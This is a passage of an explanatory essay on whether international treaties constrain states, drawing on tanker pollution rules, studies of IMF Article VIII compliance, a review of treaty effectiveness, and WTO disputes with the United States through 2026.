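These mechanisms imply that the details of an agreement matter. Koremenos (2016) argues in *The Continent of International Law* that, for treaties in general, well-chosen procedural provisions make cooperation more common and more robust. Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers, which Keohane and Martin cite, is an unusually clean test because one treaty used two different kinds of rule to address the same problem.

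Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and rinse out the others. About 0.4 percent of the oil, or 400 tons on an average voyage, had clung to the tanks, and the captain would pump the oily water into the sea before reaching port (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*). A treaty negotiated in 1954 banned such discharges within 50 nautical miles of land, but it did not work well. Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, attributes this to poor monitoring and to the flag states, the countries that register ships, which were responsible for prosecuting offenders but generally reluctant to do so.

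Its replacement, MARPOL, came into effect in 1983. It set discharge limits: no visible oil within 50 miles of the coast or in specially protected areas, no more than 60 litres per mile elsewhere, and no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. Its equipment rules required large tankers built after 1982 to have both separate tanks for ballast water and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older ships needed at least one of the two.

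In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found dramatically higher compliance with rules on tanker equipment than with limits on oil discharges, even though the equipment cost owners more. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to every voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Handling the oil carefully to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage, although this was probably less attractive to independent shipowners carrying somebody else's oil. Oil companies generally supported the limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules. Both rules covered the same countries in the same years and gave owners strong economic reasons to disobey, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

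To catch an illegal discharge, a country had to spot it from a patrol aircraft or ship, or notice that a tanker had arrived to load oil with suspiciously clean tanks. Missing equipment was much easier to detect. Inspectors could check a ship in any port or during construction, and the port's government could detain an offending tanker until it no longer threatened the sea. In the repeated game, cheating was discovered quickly and $D$ was very low, because a detained tanker earns nothing. Mitchell also credits the equipment rules with *preventing* violations, because a captain whose ship has separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to discharge.

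According to Szepes, ships released about 2 million tons of oil a year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons by 2007, and he credits MARPOL with the decline. This trend is weaker evidence than Mitchell's comparison because many other things about shipping changed in those decades. Illegal dumping also continued. In the early 2000s, routine illegal discharges released more than eight times as much oil each year as the *Exxon Valdez* spill, according to the OECD's *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*.

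In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006), Mitchell later warned against drawing quick conclusions from comparisons between treaties, because the nature of a problem affects both the rules states choose and how readily they obey them. For example, a limited number of facilities make chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species. This is part of the reason the treaty on endangered species was much harder to enforce. The tanker comparison largely avoids this difficulty because both rules dealt with the same discharges, but a design that works for ships may still fail elsewhere.

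Realism can explain part of the tanker case. The shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost them even more. American pressure helps to explain why the rules existed, but it can't easily explain why owners obeyed one half of the treaty so much better than the other. The bigger limitation of the case is that the treaty worked by controlling access to ports, which tankers need, and nobody can detain a great power's army in this way.

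### Britain's bargain over the Falklands

Lisa Martin tested linkage on economic sanctions, a matter closer to war. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), she found that countries imposing sanctions cooperated much more when an international organisation was involved. She did not treat this correlation as proof that the organisation caused the cooperation, because governments might turn to one mainly when they already agree. She also studied individual cases, including the European Community's sanctions on Argentina, a case on which she and Keohane disagreed with Mearsheimer.

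Each of Britain's partners had reason to worry that if it gave up trade with Argentina, another member would take the business. Martin found evidence that governments used the Community to reduce this fear. She attributes the larger effect to linkage with another issue. The members were already bargaining over contributions to the Community's budget, so Britain could offer concessions there in return for continued sanctions.

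Institutions can work through linkage as well as by exposing cheats, so they could have mattered here even if, as Mearsheimer objects, cheating was not the obstacle. Keohane and Martin cite public protests in some countries and challenges to governments in office as evidence that the bargain was not easy. Margaret Thatcher's government believed its survival was at stake in the Falklands War.

This reply is convincing about how hard the bargain was, but less so about whether Britain needed the Community to make it, because Britain might have found something else to offer. Commonwealth countries also gave Britain significant support, which suggests that old ties could produce some of the same help. In any case, Britain had already decided to fight when it used the Community to get help with the war, and it made concessions in return, so the Community changed what Britain's partners did far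 more than it restrained Britain.

### Enforcement from inside the state

Retaliation, reputation and linkage all depend on foreign governments, whose threats may not worry a great power. A treaty can also constrain a state through people inside it. If the treaty forms part of domestic law, a citizen or company may be able to sue the government for breaking it, and the country's own judges have authority over its officials that foreign courts lack. Exporters who expect foreign retaliation may lobby against a new tariff, and voters may turn against a government that breaks a public promise.

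Domestic enforcement can bind a state even when its outside option is good. In the repeated game, suppose that lawsuits, lobbying and lost votes would reduce a government's payoff from cheating by 2, from 5 to 3. Complying also gives it 3, so it gains nothing by cheating, even if its $D$ is 3 and foreign retaliation could not hurt it. Domestic enforcement avoids the problem of anarchy between states by using the courts and elections that already exist within them.

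An article in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, by Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter, compares courts that only governments can use with those open to individuals and private groups. Where individuals have access, more cases reach the court, and its judges challenge governments more often. States also tend to comply more with the judgments, particularly when individuals reach the international court through independent domestic courts. The European Court of Justice is a strong example. Slaughter and Walter Mattli found that, with the help of lawyers and judges in many countries, it turned political questions into legal ones and had an unexpectedly large effect on European integration. The governments under its jurisdiction were closely tied democracies, so its success may be hard to repeat.

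Domestic groups can also resist new commitments. Judith Goldstein and Martin argue that as trade rules became more like law, they changed what domestic groups knew and which of them mobilised. Stricter rules may improve compliance with existing agreements while making it harder to liberalise trade further. A manufacturer that can see in detail how a treaty will expose it to foreign competition has more reason to fight the treaty before the government signs.

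Some governments have tried hard to avoid treaties that could be enforced at home, which suggests they expect domestic enforcement to have effects. Moravcsik studied confidential British deliberations over the European Convention on Human Rights, drafted around 1950. The Convention's founders expected domestic courts, parliaments and publics to do most of the enforcing, with international supervision serving as a signal to them. Britain supported declarations of rights but opposed binding obligations and an individual right to bring complaints. Officials believed that British law already met the standard in nearly every respect, yet one senior official described "grave apprehension about what might happen at home", and a ministerial brief expressed concern about lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type".

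Britain signed only after it had won concessions that made the convention essentially unenforceable there. In the early 1950s, the United States and Britain also joined the Soviet Union and China in opposing enforceable commitments in the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. Moravcsik explains the pattern more by domestic politics than by power. New democracies wanted outside support against a return to dictatorship, while established ones saw little to gain, and dictatorships were hostile. On either explanation, a government can often block domestic enforcement when it signs. But the block may not last, since over the next five decades every West European government, including Britain's, accepted individuals' right to complain and the court's authority to rule on their cases.

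## How can researchers separate constraint from doing what a state already wanted?

If British officials were right that their country's law already met nearly all of the European Convention on Human Rights, Britain could have accepted the whole treaty, complied almost perfectly and changed very little.

Governments sign treaties they expect to keep, and they negotiate what those treaties require. This selection makes treaties look more effective than they are. High compliance may therefore mean that treaties restrain states, or that states wrote treaties that require little of them.

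### The good news about compliance

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists argued that states comply with most treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes them when they don't. Critics named this group the *managerial school*. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements, and argue that violations often result from ambiguous treaties, governments that lack the staff or money to comply, or changing economic conditions, rather than from a calculation of advantage. On this view, treaty members should treat a violation as a problem to solve through consultation, technical help and better information.

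Chayes and Chayes thought that no empirical procedure could establish the overall level of compliance, so they assumed that states are law-abiding and defended this only as a more useful starting point than the opposite assumption. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the International Whaling Convention fully observed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They still considered compliance a fair first approximation of whether a treaty works, since governments usually write treaties to require behaviour that would help solve the problem.

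Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) attack this approximation in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. She can learn little about the effect of the cuts from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

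For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is the *depth of cooperation*, or how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's requirements with conditions when governments signed it, or with the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

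Their model of a tariff treaty shows why depth matters. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Each values a payoff in the next period at 95 percent of the same payoff now. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the treaty requires longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

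The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, and the model's two countries are equally strong. If one country had a better outside option, retaliation could sustain only a shallower treaty.

If the argument is right, treaties with little enforcement should mostly be shallow. Downs and colleagues found this pattern in the superpowers' arms agreements. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number but allowed more missiles on submarines. The second agreement permitted a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with several warheads. Together with the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers, that increase made room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons. The limits closely matched what both governments already planned to build, so both could easily comply.

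Later agreements went further. The START treaty cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call this deep cooperation, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing and its past behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened next. The worry is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test. If researchers can explain away deep treaties that lack enforcement by saying that governments no longer wanted the weapons, few cases could count against the theory.

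Trade gives researchers better evidence because the rules became stricter over several decades. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers further in the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, they also made it easier to punish violations. A country that lost a case could previously block the ruling, but under the new system the members could stop a ruling only by unanimous agreement. European integration also combined deeper commitments with stronger courts.

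The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s shows what can happen to a demanding agreement without effective enforcement. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers displaced almost 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Vague wording caused some disputes about naval bases, but it can't explain ships heavier than their governments said, which show that great powers cheated deliberately. Even so, the ships might have been larger or more numerous without the treaty.

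The managerial school had already argued against relying on punishment. As Downs and colleagues quote them, Chayes and Chayes distrusted sanctions as a way to enforce treaties because only major powers can impose them alone, and because they work best against weak countries. Retaliation could also destroy cooperation worth more than the violation. They preferred openness, since a government that expects to be caught cheating expects to gain less from it.

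The managerial scholars and Downs and colleagues both cited the oil tanker rules as support for their views. The managerial scholars pointed out that the equipment was easy to inspect, while Downs and colleagues pointed out that detention cost a ship's operator about $20,000 a day. Information and punishment worked together in this case, so we can't conclude from it that either would have been enough alone.

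Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what compliance rates prove, but their remedy is less convincing, at least for the strongest states. If deep agreements need heavy punishments that only major powers can impose, there may be no one able to enforce a treaty that demands a lot from the strongest power.

### Three attempts to measure one promise

Researchers tried to solve the selection problem with statistics, by comparing states that made a legal promise with similar states that did not. Their longest debate was about Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts this article agrees not to restrict payments for current transactions. If a company owes money to a foreign supplier, for example, its government must let it obtain foreign currency to pay the bill.

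Article VIII is unusually suitable for study because countries can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting it. New members may keep existing restrictions under transitional rules that have no time limit. Once a government accepts the article, it can't withdraw. It can still break the promise, and the IMF seldom punishes governments that do.

*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) analysed 133 countries over an average of about twenty years each, controlling for economic growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments and other conditions that might drive a government to impose restrictions. For a country one year past its last restrictions, the estimated chance of having them was 87 percent without the legal commitment and 69 percent with it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The effect peaked at about 27 points after two years and almost vanished after six.

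She attributes this to governments' concern for their reputation among investors and traders. A government that has just lifted its restrictions needs to convince them that it won't bring the restrictions back, and breaking a public legal promise would make that harder. Pressure from the IMF is a less likely cause, because countries using the Fund's credit were more likely to restrict payments.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data, which cover 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and countries that had not did so in 76 percent. Let $S$ be the first figure and $N$ the second. Let $S_0$ be how often the signatories would have restricted payments if they had never signed. The gap between the two groups then has two parts:

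$$N - S = (N - S_0) + (S_0 - S).$$

The first part, $N - S_0$, is selection, and the second, $S_0 - S$, is constraint. If the signatories would have restricted payments 40 percent of the time anyway, selection accounts for 36 of the 50 points and the treaty for 14. If they would have done so 70 percent of the time, the treaty accounts for 44. Researchers can observe $N$ and $S$ but have to estimate $S_0$.

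Von Stein found good evidence that $S_0$ was low. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. After allowing for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the article.

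Simmons could control only for causes she had measured. A government's enthusiasm for open markets, which the data do not measure, might lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein therefore estimated one equation for the decision to sign and separate equations for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. She allowed the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restricting payments. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments.

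After this correction, the legal commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year of open payments. By the second year, her estimate of the effect was close to zero, compared with 23 points under the standard method. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a *screen*. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can learn something from a signature even if it doesn't bind anyone. She allowed that the IMF may still have changed governments' behaviour, not through the legal commitment but by helping to persuade them to remove restrictions before they signed.

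Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that signs in good faith may later face an unforeseen crisis, and its promise may then stop it from imposing restrictions. They also argued that countries may improve their behaviour before signing *because* they plan to sign. Von Stein had considered this but doubted it, partly because signatories behaved best in the year they signed and worse afterwards.

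Simmons and Hopkins had stronger objections to the statistics. Von Stein's equation for signing included a variable that was always 1 after a country had signed and 0 otherwise. A variable that predicts the outcome perfectly prevents the method from producing valid estimates. They also reran her model assuming no selection on unmeasured causes. The estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when they allowed for such selection. Most of the difference between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, above all how each model accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

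This finding weakens von Stein's conclusion, but it also raises a problem for Simmons. When she and Hopkins put von Stein's treatment of time into the original model, the estimated effect for such countries fell by about half, to about 12 points. The effect remained statistically significant, but its size depended on a technical choice that neither side called wrong.

Simmons and Hopkins then tried *matching*, which pairs each signatory with a very similar country that did not sign. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 countries that first accepted Article VIII in the fifth year of such a period. Most of the 1,634 possible comparison periods were poor matches because the countries in them had almost no chance of signing. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. They matched countries on their earlier restrictions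 and their estimated likelihood of signing. To capture political will, they took account of whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital, joined the world trade system and become more democratic.

Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the year after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure includes zero. The interval for the second runs from 3.9 to 43.1, so the data fit anything from a slight effect to a very large one. Matching also assumes that the paired countries don't differ in any important unmeasured way, an assumption von Stein had set out to avoid.

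The matched countries were also unlike the typical signatory in her study. Over the four years before signing, they went from having restrictions 70.5 percent of the time to 65.9 percent, so they had hardly begun to reform. The matching estimate is probably most informative about governments that removed their restrictions around the time they signed. For these countries it is reasonable evidence of constraint, but the IMF was reluctant to accept signatories that still had restrictions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the legal promise from that of the conditions of entry.

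The claim of no effect looks weak, because even von Stein found an effect of 13 points in the first year. But she was right that the law does not explain most of the 50-point gap between signatories and other countries. The evidence favours a real but short-lived constraint, though estimates of its size depend heavily on the method.

### Pooling the evidence on many treaties

A single article about currency payments may be unrepresentative. A 2022 review collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the review, which they wrote with colleagues, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.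 Some studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour.

The reviewers compared these different outcomes by converting each result to a *z-statistic*, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. This number measures how clearly an effect stands out from statistical noise, not how many children left work or how much trade grew. A small effect in a large set of trade data can have a higher z-statistic than a big effect among a few dozen countries. The review is therefore better evidence about which kinds of treaty have detectable effects than about how large those effects are. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties outside trade and finance may look ineffective because researchers have not studied them rigorously enough.

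Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman cite financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Rules for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success. This supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school, and also challenges institutionalists who expect better information alone to sustain cooperation. But governments don't add these provisions at random. They may require inspections where they most expect cheating, which would make inspections look useless, or accept sanctions only where they already mean to comply, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are.

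Selection may also explain two of the review's other findings. Researchers found larger treaty effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments consider normal. Von Stein's results suggest another explanation, that governments sign when they are already changing course.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better. One of the review's authors told the science magazine Nautilus that groups of fewer than about five countries might have more commitment and accountability, or might already be like-minded. In that case, their treaties may succeed partly because the countries had less to change. By contrast, Downs and colleagues proposed in 1996 that a small group could exclude states likely to cheat and then set itself more demanding rules.

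More recent research supports the exception for trade. Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. The estimates vary in size and even direction, but on average they show that the institutions significantly increased trade. This is good evidence that the institutions achieved their purpose, but weaker evidence that they constrained the strongest economies, which might have opened their markets anyway.

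### How little the averages say about the strongest

These statistics describe a typical country, and great powers are few and unusual. Over the 31 years, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could supply at most 155 of the 3,100 yearly observations in Simmons's data, or 5 percent. If Article VIII had no effect on those five and an effect of 18 points on every other country, the average effect would still be about 17 points.

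The matching study provides even less evidence about powerful states. Its 66 signatories all accepted the article during the period covered by the data, so Britain and France, which accepted it before 1967, are excluded. In one of the matched samples, the signatories' average income was only about $2,000 per person at the start of the six years. Poirier and Hoffman give no separate result for powerful states either.

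Giving larger economies more weight can show how much a treaty loses when a great power stays out, but not how much it would restrain one that joined. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, for example, measures a treaty's membership by its members' share of world economic output. The UN biodiversity convention scores 0.714 out of 1 on that scale because the United States has not ratified it.

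The individual records in Simmons's study are more informative, though hard to interpret. Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971, France from 1969 to 1971 and again in 1983, and Japan from 1968 to 1970, all while committed to Article VIII. Simmons did not check whether the IMF had approved these restrictions, so some may have been legal. The records at least show that the commitment did not always keep payments open in rich countries.

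Through 1997, the United States never broke the rule against rationing foreign currency. It could pay many of its foreign bills in dollars, so it probably had less reason than other countries to ration. It had little difficulty following the rule, and did so even in 1971, when it abandoned the dollar's link to gold, a more important part of the same monetary system.

For the strongest states, the most useful evidence comes from cases where a rule conflicted with something they wanted. Chayes and Chayes cite Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases of inconvenient commitments where compliance was seriously in doubt. The United States made more than 10,000 treaties and other international agreements between 1789 and 1979. Keohane was looking for interesting cases, so forty is not a complete count of the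 times the United States was tempted to break a commitment. But the small number could mean either that it seldom wants to break its word or that it seldom makes promises it might regret. Only what the United States did in those forty cases could help researchers decide between these explanations.

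## Have trade and lending rules changed what the strongest economies do?

A government that loses a trade dispute has usually done something it wanted to do that a rule forbade. Trade disputes therefore provide many of the cases where complying is inconvenient, which are hard to see in averages. They should also favour the institutionalists, since trade treaties have a better record than most other treaties. If rules can't hold a strong state to its promises on tariffs, they will probably do worse on security.

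### How the World Trade Organization enforces a ruling

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise one another, among other things, to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and to treat each other's goods equally. A government that thinks another has broken a promise has to bring the complaint itself. The case can then go through six steps:

1. The two governments hold talks.
2. If the talks fail, the complainant asks for a *panel*, usually of three trade experts, to judge the case. The accused government can block the first request but not the second.
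3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the *Appellate Body*, a standing court with seven seats. Three of its members hear each case.
4. The ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.
5. The loser gets a deadline for changing its policy. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done so, a panel rules on that as well.
6. If the loser still hasn't complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators set a yearly maximum, which should match the trade the winner is losing.

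The WTO collects no fines, so the state that wins a dispute has to carry out any retaliation itself. It normally does this by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, which makes its own importers pay more. The limit on retaliation also covers only continuing harm, so a state can break a rule, defend itself for several years, comply at the end and owe nothing for the harm it did before then.

### Three complaints against the United States

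In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel. He called them *safeguards*, temporary protections that WTO rules allow when an unforeseen surge of imports injures an industry. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained. On 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body found that all ten safeguard measures broke the rules, according to *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a chronology by the Office of the US Trade Representative.

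According to a European statement carried in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard* (2003), EU governments had approved extra duties on $2,243 million of American exports in June 2002. The duties would start automatically five days after the WTO condemned the tariffs. The special rules on safeguards let the EU do this without going to arbitrators first. European officials picked goods from states that Bush needed to win the 2004 election, including textiles from the Carolinas.

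Bush ended the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, 24 days after the ruling and more than a year ahead of schedule. In *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards*, Bush (2003) credited "changed economic circumstances" and did not mention the WTO. He had some grounds for this, since steel companies had merged and car makers were lobbying for cheaper steel. But Deseret News' *Bush yields to WTO, lifts tariffs on steel* (2003) reported that the head of U.S. Steel complained that week that the industry's consolidation was at best one-third complete, and that one of Bush's aides admitted that "Defiance had real costs". The timing is hard to explain without the ruling and the threat that came with it. Even so, the United States had kept the tariffs for 21 of the planned 36 months and paid no penalty.

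Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies took much longer. In 2002 Brazil argued that the subsidies led farmers to grow too much cotton and so lowered the world price. A panel largely agreed in 2004, and the United States changed its programmes piecemeal. Congress abolished one that had paid out nearly $3.9 billion since 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brazil thought the changes were inadequate, and a second panel agreed in 2007.

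Brazil asked to retaliate against $3 billion of trade. The arbitrators' formulas allowed $829.3 million for the year starting in April 2010. Brazil had pointed out that tariffs on American goods would hurt its own manufacturers, who needed those goods as inputs. The arbitrators therefore let it apply $268.3 million of the total through *cross-retaliation*, which means suspending promises in a different field, such as protecting American patents and copyrights.

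The threat led the United States to negotiate. It agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton growers, and Brazil postponed retaliation while Congress prepared a new farm law. American officials also weakened the threat in 2010 by shutting Brazilian banks out of the American export credit guarantee programme, because Brazil's retaliation rights depended partly on how many guarantees went through those banks. Those rights fell, although total use of the programme had grown since 2008.

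The yearly payments stopped in October 2013, after the fund had received nearly $496 million. The 2014 farm law then removed cotton from the price and income supports that other crops kept. In October 2014 the United States made a last payment of $300 million, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* describes this as paying Brazil not to retaliate so that the United States could go on subsidising. That describes the payments fairly but understates what cotton farmers lost in the 2014 law. The loss lasted only until 2018, when Congress made seed cotton eligible for the main subsidy programmes again.

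The third complainant was Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people whose online betting industry served American customers. It complained in March 2003 that American laws against remote betting broke a promise to open the market in recreational services. The United States denied having promised anything about gambling. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, treats the case as an example of how such promises can have unexpected consequences.

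The Appellate Body ruled for Antigua in April 2005, though on narrow grounds. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and American companies alike in remote betting on horse races. A panel found in March 2007 that the United States had still not complied.

In its WTO gambling dispute with the United States, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States answered that only horse racing counted and that Antigua's loss was $500,000, according to *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law. The arbitrators set the amount at $21 million. Antigua could not restrict American services without harming itself, so they let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead. Meanwhile, the United States began negotiating with other members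 to withdraw the commitment it had broken.

Antigua got formal permission to retaliate against the United States in January 2013 but had not used it by June 2014, IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reported. In January 2025 officials put the sum owed at about $500 million, according to Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*. The prime minister's chief of staff said that month that a settlement might take another generation. He added that the United States was still Antigua's most important trading partner, which probably explains much of the restraint.

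| Complainant | Dispute | Retaliation allowed | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and seven others | Steel tariffs | Extra duties on $2.2 billion of exports (EU alone) | Ended the tariffs within a month of the final ruling |
| Brazil | Cotton subsidies | $829 million in 2010 | Changed some programmes and paid about $800 million |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Online gambling | $21 million a year | Kept its laws and reached no settlement |

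### How much the complainant's size explains

All three complainants won their cases, but those with larger economies got better results, roughly as the weaker realist claim predicts. The retaliation rule contributes to this because it limits retaliation according to the trade a country has lost, and small countries trade less. A loss that ruins an industry in Antigua therefore yields a penalty that hardly anyone in Washington would notice. Antigua's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than his country's, according to WIC News' *Browne* (2018).

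But the cases also differed in how easily the United States could comply. Bush could end the steel tariffs without Congress. Changing the cotton subsidies required an act of Congress, which usually rewrites farm law about every five years, and opening the gambling market would have meant changing criminal laws. Some of the disputed policies were also worth more to the United States than others. With so many differences, three disputes are not enough to determine how much of the outcome was due to the complainant's power.

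Cotton offers a slightly better comparison, because other countries objected to the same subsidies. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali raised the matter at the WTO outside the usual channels rather than joining Brazil's case (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Brazil's growers got about $800 million. The four African governments got no comparable payment, although they shared in any rise in the cotton price that resulted from the American reforms. This comparison is also imperfect, because the four had never won a ruling, but a poor country has less reason to spend years in litigation if it could not retaliate after winning.

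The EU could have threatened American exports without a trade court, but the ruling strengthened its threat. It gave eight governments the same verdict at the same time, and it made retaliation lawful, so the United States had no good excuse to retaliate in turn. The United States also won many more cases than it lost, and ignoring this one would have encouraged other countries to ignore the rulings it won. Brazil gained more from the rules, because permission to suspend patents let it threaten retaliation that would not mainly hurt its own factories. The WTO seems to have increased the power complainants already had, so it did little for Antigua, which had little to begin with.

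### The court without judges

The United States later stopped the appeals system from working. WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so a single objection can leave a seat empty. The United States objected to every appointment from 2017 onwards, under presidents of both parties. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case.

A government that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which is not functioning, so the ruling never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an *appeal into the void*. The United States made such an appeal in February 2026 after losing a case over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. At the meeting where it appealed, it also blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that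 it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November it had blocked them 102 times, despite a proposal from 132 members to make them (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

American officials say the judges invented obligations that members had never accepted, and they list 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not they are right, their complaint is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that institutions have no effect of their own, because a government would hardly spend nine years disabling a court that had no effect on it. The blockade fits the weaker claim much better, since the court constrained the United States until the United States decided it would no longer accept this.

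A second dispute over steel suggests what the court had contributed. In 2018 President Donald Trump put a 25 percent tariff on steel under a national security law. The EU retaliated within months, without waiting for a ruling. American lawyers argued in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) that members had never agreed to let anyone review what a state does for its essential security. Panels rejected this argument in 2022, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States appealed to the court, which could no longer hear cases, and so kept the rulings from taking effect. Washington eventually exempted a quota of European steel but kept the tariff.

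The EU's retaliation in 2018 achieved less than its threat to retaliate had in 2003. The missing court may be part of the reason. Trump also valued tariffs more than Bush did, which might be enough to explain the difference.

Some members, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves in place of appeals. Wider reform has made little progress. A day of talks at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced "no meaningful outcome", according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The next month, American officials told other members that they did not think even a reformed system would be viable, according to participants who spoke to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

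### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The tariffs included a baseline of 10 percent on all trading partners, up to 25 percent on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, as ASIL sets out. China, Canada and Brazil complained to the WTO, but none could expect a binding ruling.

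Other governments had to rely on their own bargaining power. China imposed tariffs of up to 125 percent in response and restricted its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. In May 2025 the two governments agreed to a truce that cut the new American tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent. The EU drew up countermeasures against €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States.

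American judges were the first to stop the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the emergency law does not authorise a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The government had to return the money to importers, and had refunded $81 billion by mid-July (China Daily, *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs*, 2026). Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion by March 2026.

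The administration soon rebuilt much of the tariff programme it had lost. Wiseman (2026) explains in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that it first imposed a 10 percent tariff under a provision with a 150-day limit. On 24 July, the day that tariff ran out, duties of 10 or 12.5 percent took effect on 60 trading partners that supply 99.4 percent of American imports. The stated reason was that these partners had failed to ban goods made with forced labour. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes in *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) that the new duties preserve much of the old programme's structure and economic effect.

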